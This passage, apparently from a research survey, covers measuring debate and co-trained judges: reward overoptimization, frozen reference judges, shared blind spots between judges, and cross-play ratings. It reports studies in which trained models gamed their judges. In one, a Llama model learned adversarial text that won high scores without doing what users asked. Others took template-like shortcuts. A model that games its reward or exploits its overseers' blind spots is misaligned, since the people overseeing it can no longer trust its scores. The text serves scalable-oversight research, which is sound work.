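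*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports a related result for models that score answers on a continuous scale. The variance of the scores across the initial model's answers strongly predicted how much one pass of training improved that model, but the accuracy of the scores did not always predict it. To find out whether training with a judge can improve a model, researchers therefore need to compare the judge's verdicts on correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The paired answers in the experiments on the shelf life of judges allow this comparison, but an MCC calculated over all questions together does not.

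For the same reason, a study of debates between untrained models cannot show how useful the verdicts would be as a reward. Elasky and colleagues leave that question open.

Even a judge that is almost always right can be a poor teacher if its few errors fall in bad places. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, analyse debaters that face one question after another. After each debate they see the verdict but never the correct answer, and they have to work out which of several possible rules the judge follows. For any constant d above 1, the paper constructs a problem with two properties:

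- If every verdict follows the true rule, the best learner gives at most d wrong answers, however long the sequence.
- If k verdicts can be corrupted, every learner can be forced to give a number of wrong answers at least proportional to d × k.

In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k corrupted labels cause only about k extra mistakes in the long run. But in debate, the share of wrong answers can stay many times larger than the share of wrong verdicts, even with more practice.

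This is compatible with the more optimistic result of Rad and colleagues, who assume that the judge's errors are random. In the theorem, the errors can fall where they do the most harm, on a problem designed to be vulnerable to them. A real judge is probably somewhere between these two cases, but debaters that search for its mistakes will tend to move it towards the worse one.

### When the judge learns from the debates it causes

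The judges in both mathematics experiments were frozen. Image experiments from 2026 compare judge accuracy and answer accuracy while the judge is learning. They build on a 2018 test in which a classifier had to recognise digits from a few pixels. The judge is a small neural network that classifies an image after seeing four of its 36 cells. The proposer sees the whole image and names a class, such as the digit 7, then the proposer and critic choose which cells to reveal.

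The players are search procedures, not neural networks. They use minimax, so each picks the move that works out best for it if the opponent also plays as well as possible. They could search every possible play with a frozen judge, but a learning judge changes at every step, which would make a full search too slow. Instead, they find the best moves within a sample of 1,296 plays per image. The judge then takes one training step towards the correct class on the play they chose. The players respond to each new judge immediately, so there is no second learner that could fall behind the judge or get caught in a cycle with it.

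The experiments varied what the critic was trying to do. Under the asymmetric rule, it only tries to lower the judge's probability for the proposer's class. Under the symmetric rule, it names a class of its own before any cells are revealed, and each player wants its class to get the higher probability. Under the last-commitment rule, the critic names its class only after all four cells are visible. In some versions the judge could see the named classes, and in others it saw only the cells. On handwritten digits, the results were:

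| Rule and number of turns | Judge accuracy, classes hidden | Answer accuracy, classes hidden | Judge accuracy, classes visible | Answer accuracy, classes visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric, 2 | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Asymmetric, 4 | 85.2% | 86.8% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Symmetric, 2 | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Symmetric, 4 | 58.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Last commitment, 2 | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
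| Last commitment, 4 | 81.4% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 88.8% |

Under the symmetric rule with hidden classes, the answers were right about 90% of the time, but the judge was right less than 60% of the time. The critic often did best by naming the same class as the proposer. The difference between their scores was then zero whatever the judge saw, so neither player had any reason to reveal informative cells. The judge saw what amounted to a random selection, and a judge trained on random cells scores 60.6%. The proposer still had to choose a class that no rival could beat, which was usually the correct one. Someone who looked only at judge accuracy would have concluded that this form of debate had failed.

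Once the judge could see the classes, its accuracy matched answer accuracy almost exactly, because it had learned to accept the proposer's class nearly every time. It still gave somewhat lower scores to false claims when the cells were evidence against them. The proposer compared all ten classes before choosing one, so even a small penalty could lead it to choose the correct class. Consultancy worked just as well, with 94.4% on both measures, although debate had done better than consultancy with a frozen judge.

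In another design, the judge gave only the probability that the proposer's class was correct. Its loss fell steadily, but the answers became almost useless. Ten of the thirteen judges trained this way ended with answer accuracies between 9.8% and 10.3%, where chance is 10%, and the best of the other three reached only 20.4%.

A plausible explanation is that the judge and proposer settled into a state that kept the judge's loss low. If the judge gives every claim a 10% chance, the proposer gains nothing by choosing the true class over another, and will be right about one time in ten. The judge's estimate is then well calibrated. Its log loss is about 0.33, less than half that of a judge that gives every claim a 50% chance. It would also be right 90% of the time by rejecting every claim. A judge that must name the correct class itself cannot lower its loss this way, because bad answers from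 the proposer do not make its task easier.

### How much better an honest argument scores

When the judge accepts nearly everything the proposer says, judge accuracy closely matches answer accuracy and doesn't show whether the judge would have penalised a lie. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary method, OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of the simple mathematics questions they tried, so OpenTrust would give the judge an accuracy above 90% without any oversight.

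They propose a different measure, the agent score difference (ASD). Researchers have a model argue for the true answer and, separately, for a false one, and record how far the judge believes it each time:

ASD = log(probability of the true answer after an argument for it) − log(probability of the false answer after an argument for it).

If the judge believes the honest argument with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero, which correctly indicates that honest arguments score no higher than dishonest ones.

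When equally capable debaters argue for both answers at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is under study. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1, and the ASD carries the same information as an ordinary score for the judge's confidence in the correct answer. This doesn't hold in consultancy, because the judge hears only one side.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several methods on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a version of the ASD based on squared errors, which works out as twice the difference between the two probabilities and so ranges from −2 to 2:

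| Method | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, with no arguments | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Consultants who could answer the judge's questions were almost as persuasive when they were wrong as when they were right. Debate did best, but its lead over a judge working alone was modest, and the experiment was small.

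Like Youden's J, the ASD compares how correct and incorrect answers fare, but it uses answers that researchers assign rather than those the proposer actually gives. This makes it useful late in a successful run, when the proposer gives too few wrong answers to estimate J. However, it relies on models that can lie convincingly on request. When Kenton and colleagues instructed their untrained proposer to give wrong answers, it sometimes wrote things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read them. Such clumsy arguments would make the ASD look much better than it would be against a model that had learned to deceive.

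### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Does the trained proposer give correct answers? | Answer accuracy on held-out questions |
| Can people rely on the judge's verdicts? | Judge accuracy or MCC, with the shares of correct and wrong answers it accepts |
| Is the reward pushing the proposer towards correct answers? | J among several answers to the same question |
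| Would a lie have earned less than the truth? | Agent score difference, with the most convincing lies available |

If a run is meant to produce a good proposer, a fall in judge accuracy is a reason to check which errors have become more common, but not by itself a reason to stop. Wrongful rejections mostly slow the proposer's progress until the judge rejects nearly every correct answer. Wrongful acceptances may soon reverse that progress if the proposer can trigger them.

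Answer accuracy from a single run cannot show whether training the judge was worthwhile, because a proposer can improve even if the judge is frozen or getting worse. Researchers would need to do a second run with the judge frozen at its starting point and compare the two runs' answers on the same held-out questions.

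## Scoring with a frozen reference judge

Researchers may know the correct answers to only a small share of the questions in a run. For the rest, they can check the co-trained judge against a reference judge, which is frozen and gives no reward. They save debates from every checkpoint, score them with both judges, and compare the scores.

Because the reference judge is frozen, any real change in its scores must come from the debates. Suppose that over a run the co-trained judge goes from accepting 60% of the proposer's answers to accepting 80%, while the reference judge goes from 60% to 62%. Either the co-trained judge has become easier to persuade, or it now recognises good answers that the reference judge rejects.

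The debaters never train on the reference judge's verdicts, so training does not directly reward them for exploiting that judge's errors. Researchers weaken this protection if they use the reference judge's scores to choose which checkpoint to keep.

### Three kinds of reference judge

An early snapshot is a copy of the co-trained judge from the start of the run. The two judges begin as the same model, so any disagreement between them on the same debate comes from training or from randomness in their verdicts.

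Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, used this idea with an image generator that scores its own pictures. They saved a copy of its judging component after 250 training steps, and for each picture z made from a prompt x they calculated

h = (current judge's score for z, given x) − (saved judge's score for z, given x).

Any bias the two judges share cancels out, so h measures only what has changed since the copy was made. Chen and Pan describe the saved judge as "a stationary reference rather than an absolute quality judgment". In their final system, the saved judge gave the reward and the current one served only as a monitor, but h means the same either way. When h grew unusually large, they got scores from a separate panel of image-rating models.

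An independent judge of similar strength comes from a different model, or at least from different training data. If the debaters have found a quirk in the co-trained judge, the independent judge may not share it.

Researchers can use a stronger judge's verdicts in place of ground-truth answers. Scoring every debate in training this way is usually too expensive, but researchers can score a sample from each checkpoint. For questions that nobody can answer, these verdicts may be the only reference available.

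| Reference judge | If it agrees with the co-trained judge | If the two diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | Training has changed few of the judge's verdicts on these debates | Training has changed the judge, for better or worse |
| Independent judge of similar strength | The debaters' success doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, though both judges may share an error | The debaters may be exploiting the co-trained judge, or it may have learned something the reference judge hasn't |
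| Stronger judge | The verdicts are probably right, except where the stronger judge is also wrong | The co-trained judge is probably wrong |

### From test models to gold judges

The method resembles testing a model on data it did not train on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to preference models. They split a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They used one to reward a chatbot during training and the other only to score the results.

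The two scores agreed closely at first, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first, which suggests that the chatbot was exploiting errors specific to the first model. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. Bai and colleagues caution that the experiments are not conclusive, because both preference models might fail in the same way.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the reference judge's scores as the ground truth. Their judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, which stood in for human raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its preferences. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

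They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The proxy score kept rising with d, but the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score, α governs early progress, and β governs how quickly further optimisation undoes it. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. A researcher who saw only the proxy score could not tell that either point had passed. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

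*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proposes a different formula, based on the square root of a logarithm.

Recent experiments apply the same design to language models that grade open-ended answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o mini gave the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, graded answers to a separate set of questions. The gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

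Yang and colleagues look at the direction of the two curves, not the size of the gap between them. If the gold judge were always ten points too strict, its curve would be ten points lower but have the same shape, so a constant bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises. This argument fails if the gold judge's errors change during the run, for example because later answers adopt a style that it underrates. The researchers therefore also looked at which criteria GPT-4o mini wrongly marked as met, and found signs that the model was relying on template-like shortcuts.

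*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) uses a more specific measure. It takes the criteria that the training judge has newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, and calculates what share of them a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejects. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Researchers could apply the same measure in a debate experiment to the answers that the co-trained judge newly accepts.

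The training judge was frozen in each of these experiments, so the divergence could not have come from the judge learning. A co-trained judge might diverge from the reference judge because it has learned to recognise good answers that the reference judge still rejects. The same divergence is therefore weaker evidence of exploitation when the judge is also being trained.

### Staleness

A reference judge that is accurate at the start of a run can become unreliable by the end because the answers it judges have changed. Researchers call this staleness.

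Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, observed it while training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems without reference answers. As in Pan and colleagues' experiment, the model's most common answer to each problem became the provisional label. If fewer than 40% of the solutions agreed on it, the same model acted as a verifier and checked the leading candidate answers by substituting each one back into the problem. If at least 60% agreed, the researchers trusted the label enough to train the verifier on it.

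In one version of the experiment, the verifier stayed frozen while the generator kept learning. The verifier's error rate rose above 35%, but fell to a very low level when both learned together. The frozen verifier also held back the generator, which solved 9.8% of the problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 18.2% when the verifier kept learning.

We can't tell from this exactly how stale a reference judge would become. The frozen verifier helped choose the training labels, so its mistakes could affect what the generator learned, and the two verifiers ended up judging answers from different generators. We also can't tell from Chen and Pan, who found that a frozen judge's correlation with their outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the image generator changed. That judge gave the reward, so the generator was learning to exploit it. A reference judge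 outside the training loop should deteriorate more slowly.

However, a judge can do worse on newer answers even if nobody has trained a model against it. Singh, Xu and colleagues found this with judges trained on weaker models' answers. Gupta and Joshi cite another study, also outside reinforcement learning, in which a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones. They recommend measuring a judge's errors on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of the run.

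A stale judge can also be too harsh. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studies judges whose own answers serve as the answer key for other models. Such a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrates more accurate models because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

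This can hide most of a proposer's progress. Suppose that a reference judge knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and marks the proposer by comparing answers:

| | Early proposer | Late proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge also knows | 50 | 70 |
| Correct answers that the judge doesn't know | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's own | 15 | 5 |
| Other wrong answers | 35 | 5 |
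| True accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 65% | 75% |

The proposer improved by 40 points, but the judge's score rose by only 10. A judge that reads a debate should do better than this, because a good argument can change its verdict. Still, a flat reference score late in a run may mean only that the proposer has become more capable than the judge.

The obvious remedy is to update the reference judge, which works only if the update brings in new information. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels from the gold model. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, the final gain is

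k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k if every round works as well as the first. Chen and Pan instead updated their judge on labels it had produced itself. Its agreement with the outside panel recovered a little after each of five updates, but the peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

Replacing the reference judge partway through a run also makes the earlier and later scores incomparable, because they come from different judges. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the debates from every checkpoint and having the new judge score all of them.

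### Shared blind spots

A reference judge can't reveal an error that it also makes. The clearest demonstration comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Yale and Meta. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored a large set of responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict the scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first and had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Each of the smaller judges then supplied the reward for training other language models to follow instructions.

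With the judges that didn't reason, the training judge's scores approached the maximum while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. This is a familiar pattern, and using larger judges only delayed the decline.

With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. The gold judge's scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the responses of one model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to write adversarial text that won high scores without doing what the user had asked, even though rising scores would usually be interpreted as a success. They changed the gold judge's instructions several times, but it still failed to detect the problem.

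The same model also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared two responses at a time, did even better by similar means:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with a comparing judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
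| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

For the first Llama model, the training judge, the gold judge and the benchmark's judge all gave high scores to creative writing that did not deserve them. Models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower on the benchmark, so the effect was not universal.

How the training judge was trained made a large difference. The researchers also trained reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores without showing them its reasoning. For the 4B version, this barely changed agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect). But models trained with these judges got high scores from the training judge and low scores from the gold judge. One plausible explanation is that judges that learn from the gold judge's reasoning also pick up some of its weaknesses. If so, a reference judge is least useful for checking a judge that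 learned from its reasoning, even though the two will agree most often.

Judges with no such connection also share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

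n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. So a reference judge from another model family is better than a retrained copy of the same model, but still far from independent. A different kind of system may not be independent either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

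The more the two judges' errors correlate, the less confidence their agreement should give. Suppose the co-trained judge and the reference judge are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of debates and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, both are right on about 70% and both are wrong on about 10%, so when they agree, they are right only 87% of the time. The real figure could be lower still, because these correlations come from ordinary responses. Training favours arguments that work on the co-trained judge, and some of those will also work on the reference judge.

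Judges can also share a blind spot because they follow the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model to the original when given the list of criteria used in training, but preferred the original when they didn't have the list. Training had made the answers more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but also less accurate and less concise. A reference judge given the same instructions as the co-trained judge can't detect this kind of problem, however capable it is.

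Checking whether the judges contradict themselves or each other won't necessarily help. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that errors that are both shared and internally consistent produce no contradictions. In the Yale and Meta study, people discovered the problem by reading the responses. The sudden acceleration in the gold judge's scores would have been a good reason to start reading them.

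### When the co-trained judge and a snapshot disagree

Suppose researchers give 200 debates from the end of a run to the co-trained judge and to a snapshot of it from the start. The judges agree on 160. In the other 40, the snapshot accepts the proposer's answer and the co-trained judge rejects it.

Perhaps the proposer has learned to cite theorems that don't exist, and the co-trained judge has learned to notice. Or perhaps the critic has learned to raise confident objections to correct answers, and the co-trained judge has learned to believe them. Suppose that 136 of the 160 agreed verdicts are right in both cases:

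| What happened | Correct answers among the 40 | Co-trained judge's accuracy | Snapshot's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge learned to spot false citations | 6 | 85% | 71% |
| The judge learned to believe false objections | 34 | 71% | 85% |

The verdicts are identical in the two cases, so no calculation based on them can show which judge is better. A third judge could break the tie, but it might share an error with one of the first two. Researchers also can't assume that the newer or the older judge is right. Pan and colleagues studied co-trained judges that became much more accurate on their own solutions to mathematics problems, so the newer judge was probably better in that case. Chen and Pan tested their image judges on fixed pairs of good and bad pictures, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The judge that shared parameters with the generator fell from 0.812 to 0.630,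 so the snapshot would have been better in that case.

Only ground truth can settle the matter, but it doesn't take much of it. If D is the share of debates on which the judges disagree, and w is the share of those disagreements in which the co-trained judge is right, then

co-trained judge's accuracy − snapshot's accuracy = D(2w − 1).

In the first case, this is 0.2 × (2 × 0.85 − 1) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. Researchers therefore need correct answers only for the 40 disputed debates, or for a random sample of them. With a sample of 15, the result would be statistically significant about four times in five. The people who check the answers should not know which judge gave which verdict.

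Both judges are wrong in 24 of the 160 verdicts they agree on, and checking only the disputed debates will never reveal these errors. Researchers should also check a random sample of the agreed verdicts. In this example, about three in every 20 would be wrong.

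## Playing checkpoints against each other

The accuracy tables described earlier give results for each judge with two copies of the same debater. They can't show whether a late debater would beat an early one, or whether a critic from the end of a run still catches the mistakes that earlier critics caught. Researchers test this with cross-play, in which players from different points in training or different runs face each other.

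### Opponents from other generations

Cross-play comes from research on coevolution, where scores against current opponents can't be used to measure progress because the opponents are changing too (the Red Queen effect). In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation, after the run is over, against the best opponents from every earlier generation. They called the result a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes a later version by Nolfi and Floreano, the master tournament, which adds opponents from later generations. In a table of one population's generations against the other's, this fills in both sides of the diagonal instead of one.

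Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress against those from earlier generations, and global progress against new opponents too, ideally all possible ones.

Nobody can test a player against all possible opponents, so researchers use substitutes. One substitute is opponents from later in the same run, which the player has never met. Miconi (2009) used opponents from other runs of the same experiment. This is probably a harder test, because those opponents don't descend from the ones the player trained against. Neither method tests the player against opponents that no run has produced.

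Historical progress doesn't guarantee global progress. Nolfi and Floreano evolved robots against a "hall of fame", an archive of the best opponents from every past generation. As Simione and Nolfi recount, the robots steadily improved against the archive but were less effective than robots evolved without one. They had fitted their behaviour to the growing set of old opponents.

Simione and Nolfi tested for historical and global progress in the predators and prey that had evolved under their own method. To test for historical progress, they compared how each generation did against old and current opponents. Predators from generation 130,000 did significantly better against prey from generation 70,000 than against current prey. Prey from generation 140,000 likewise did better against predators from generation 70,000 than against current predators. Strictly, though, the first comparison shows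 that the prey had become harder for those predators to catch, since it tests the same predators against both sets of prey.

The test for global progress is more direct because it holds the opponents fixed. Predators from generation 80,000 scored significantly higher against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000 did. Prey from generation 120,000 did better against the final predators than prey from generation 70,000 did. With only five runs, the points where progress seems to stop are rough estimates.

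They also pitted the final robots from different evolutionary methods against each other. Predators from their method scored higher against prey from the ordinary method than against prey from their own, so the ordinary method had produced prey that were easier to catch.

### DeepMind's heat map

Kenton and colleagues used cross-play to find out when their proposer and critic stopped learning. They couldn't tell from the win rate between the current players, which was fairly stable.

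The checkpoints came from a run in which critiques were limited to 100 words. Each proposer played against the critic from the same point in training, and against critics from 5% of the run earlier and later. In the heat map of the results, each row is a critic checkpoint, each column is a proposer checkpoint, and the colour shows how often the proposer wins.

These invented numbers show how to read such a table:

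| Proposer's win rate (invented) | Proposer at 10% of training | Proposer at 15% | Proposer at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at 10% of training | **60%** | 64% | not played |
| Critic at 15% | 57% | **61%** | 65% |
| Critic at 20% | not played | 58% | **62%** |

Along a row the critic stays the same, so the rising win rate means the proposer is improving. Down a column the proposer stays the same, so the falling win rate means the critic is improving. A training log would contain only the win rates on the diagonal, which barely change.

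In the real heat map, win rates rose along the rows until about 40% of the way through training, then stopped rising consistently. They decreased down the columns for roughly the first 25% of training. So the critic seems to have stopped improving first, and the proposer at about the time its answer accuracy levelled off. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling.

Because only nearby checkpoints were paired, this is stronger evidence about the later part of the run than the earlier part. If the players had been cycling, they would have kept gaining on their current opponents, and the rows and columns would have kept showing improvement. They showed none after 40% of training, which is evidence against cycling in that period unless the cycles were much shorter than 5% of training. Before 40%, some of the gains may have held only against nearby checkpoints. The proposer from 40% might have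 forgotten how to answer the critic from 10%, for example, but the two were never paired. Answer accuracy rose over the same period, which suggests that much of the proposer's progress was real. A few matches between distant checkpoints would test this directly.

The critic's progress is harder to interpret. Early in training it often conceded that the proposer was right, but by the end it rarely did. It also learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped and to complain about ambiguous wording in the problem. Any of these changes could lower the proposer's win rate, but only some help a judge find the truth.

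The judge was frozen, so the same standard applied to every cell. But a rising row shows only that the proposer persuades this judge more often. The proposer trained without a critic also won more and more verdicts from a frozen judge, while its answers got worse.

### Adding a third axis for the judge

If the judge is co-trained, a table of proposers and critics is incomplete, because the result of each match also depends on which judge checkpoint decides it. When a proposer from step 200 meets a critic from step 100, there isn't even an obvious choice of judge. Researchers therefore need a table with three axes. Let

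W(i, j, k) = the share of debates that proposer j wins against critic k when judge i decides.

A training log contains only the win rates W(0,0,0), W(1,1,1), W(2,2,2) and so on. To isolate one participant, researchers change its checkpoint and hold the other two fixed. If a later proposer wins more often, it has become more persuasive to that judge against that critic. If a later critic lowers the win rate, the critic has become more persuasive. If only the judge changes and the win rate differs, the judge's standards have changed, but they could be better or worse.

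With ten checkpoints of each participant, the full table has 1,000 cells. Even if every judge scores the same saved transcripts, this takes 100 sets of debates and 1,000 rounds of judging. A much smaller sample answers most of the important questions:

1. Pair each proposer with the critics from the same checkpoint and the ones immediately before and after it, as in the heat map. This takes 28 sets of debates.
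2. Choose an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, and pair those three proposers with those three critics in every combination. Three of the nine pairings are already in the first step, so this adds six.
3. Have the early, middle and late judges score all 34 sets.
4. Have each of the other seven judges score only the debates between players from its own moment in training, to complete the curve that the log would show.

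This takes 34 sets of debates and 109 rounds of judging, about a third of the debates and a ninth of the judging in the full table. With 200 questions, the number of debates falls from 20,000 to 6,800. The reduction is smaller if the judge can ask questions during the debate.

The neighbouring pairings show when each player stops learning, and the distant ones show whether it has forgotten anything. Comparing results across the three judges shows whether they depend on which judge is used. If the late proposer beats the early critic more often than the early proposer did, and this holds with all three judges, the proposer has probably become more persuasive in general. If the gain appears only with the late judge, the proposer and judge may have adapted to each other. Researchers can then add judges from between the middle and late checkpoints to find out when this happened.

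### Turning results into ratings

A large table of win rates is hard to take in, so researchers often summarise it by giving each player a rating. The most common is the Elo system from chess, which Radhakrishnan also used. If two players have ratings E₁ and E₂, the probability that the first one wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Turned round, the formula gives the rating gap that a win rate implies:

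E₁ − E₂ = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)).

In chess, ratings change after every game. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the rule as

new rating = old rating + K(S − P),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. This suits players whose strength changes over time. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so it makes more sense to collect all the results first and find the ratings that fit them best.

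Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did this for 20 debaters on questions from QuALITY. They created the debaters by giving four existing models from OpenAI and Anthropic different amounts of help, without training them. Some used best-of-N sampling, some revised their arguments after criticism from another model, and some did both.

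Khan and colleagues ranked their debaters with a Swiss tournament, in which each round pairs players with similar records. This took 40 matches instead of the 190 needed for every debater to meet every other. A Swiss tournament is less suitable for checkpoints because it rarely pairs very strong players with very weak ones, so it could miss a late checkpoint that can no longer beat an early one.

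### A new judge changes the ratings

GPT-4 Turbo judged the tournament, and Khan and colleagues then gave the same transcripts to two other judges. No debater changed, and neither did a word of the debates. These are the results of three of the matches, with the rating gap that each win rate implies in brackets:

| First debater against second debater | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
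|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 with critiques against GPT-3.5 Turbo without help | 70.5% (+151) | 78.7% (+227) | 86.5% (+323) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with best-of-16 against Claude 2.1 without help | 52.7% (+19) | 49.7% (−2) | 42.3% (−54) |
| GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-4 against Claude 2.1 with best-of-8 | 53.6% (+25) | 57.3% (+51) | 51.5% (+10) |

In the first match, all the judges prefer the same debater, but the gap is more than twice as large with GPT-4 Turbo as with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges generally spread the ratings further apart, because they are better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A less reliable judge pulls every win rate towards 50%. If GPT-4 Turbo had decided 44% of the debates in this match by tossing a coin, the preferred debater's win rate would have been 70.5%, the same as with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

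In the second match, changing the judge reverses the result. In the third, the gap is smallest with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, so its ratings don't simply exaggerate the gaps found with other judges. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 Turbo had also chosen the arguments for best-of-N sampling, and Claude 2.1 with best-of-N did less well with judges that had different preferences. Each match consisted of 291 questions argued from both sides, so each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points. Only the smaller differences could be due to chance.

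Training the judge along with the debaters could change the debaters' ratings even when the debaters themselves stay the same. If the judge became better at recognising strong arguments, the rating gap between saved copies of an early and a late debater would widen. Someone who rated each new debater with the latest judge could mistake the judge's improvement for faster progress by the debaters.

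People may also rank debaters differently than AI judges do. In the ratings that combine all three AI judges, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 scored 79 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with best-of-16 scored −60. But when Khan and colleagues tested both debaters with human judges, the two had very similar results.

Sometimes a new judge makes little difference. Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge their debaters, and the resulting win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the judge used in training. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit quirks of their own judge. But a high correlation doesn't show that gaps in win rate are equally large under both judges, since it can stay the same even if one judge's win rates are all closer to 50%, so it is best to report separate ratings for each judge.

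### The zero point and fixed opponents

Elo ratings have no natural zero, because only the differences between them affect the predictions. Balduzzi and colleagues set the average rating to zero, while Khan and colleagues set the rating of unassisted Claude 2.1 to zero.

Setting the average rating to zero is a poor choice for a training run because each new checkpoint can change the average. Suppose three checkpoints are 100 points apart, with ratings of −100, 0 and 100. Adding a fourth that is 100 points stronger than the best of them changes the ratings to −150, −50, 50 and 150. The first three each lose 50 points without getting any worse. Arnesen and colleagues report each debater's expected win rate against an average checkpoint, which also depends on which checkpoints are included.

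The usual remedy is to include anchors, fixed players that take part in every tournament. Casas describes an early example by Noble and Watson, who evolved poker players and included some hand-written strategies among their opponents. These strategies weren't especially good, but they never changed, so they gave a fixed point of comparison. In debate, an anchor could be a saved debater from before the run or from another project.

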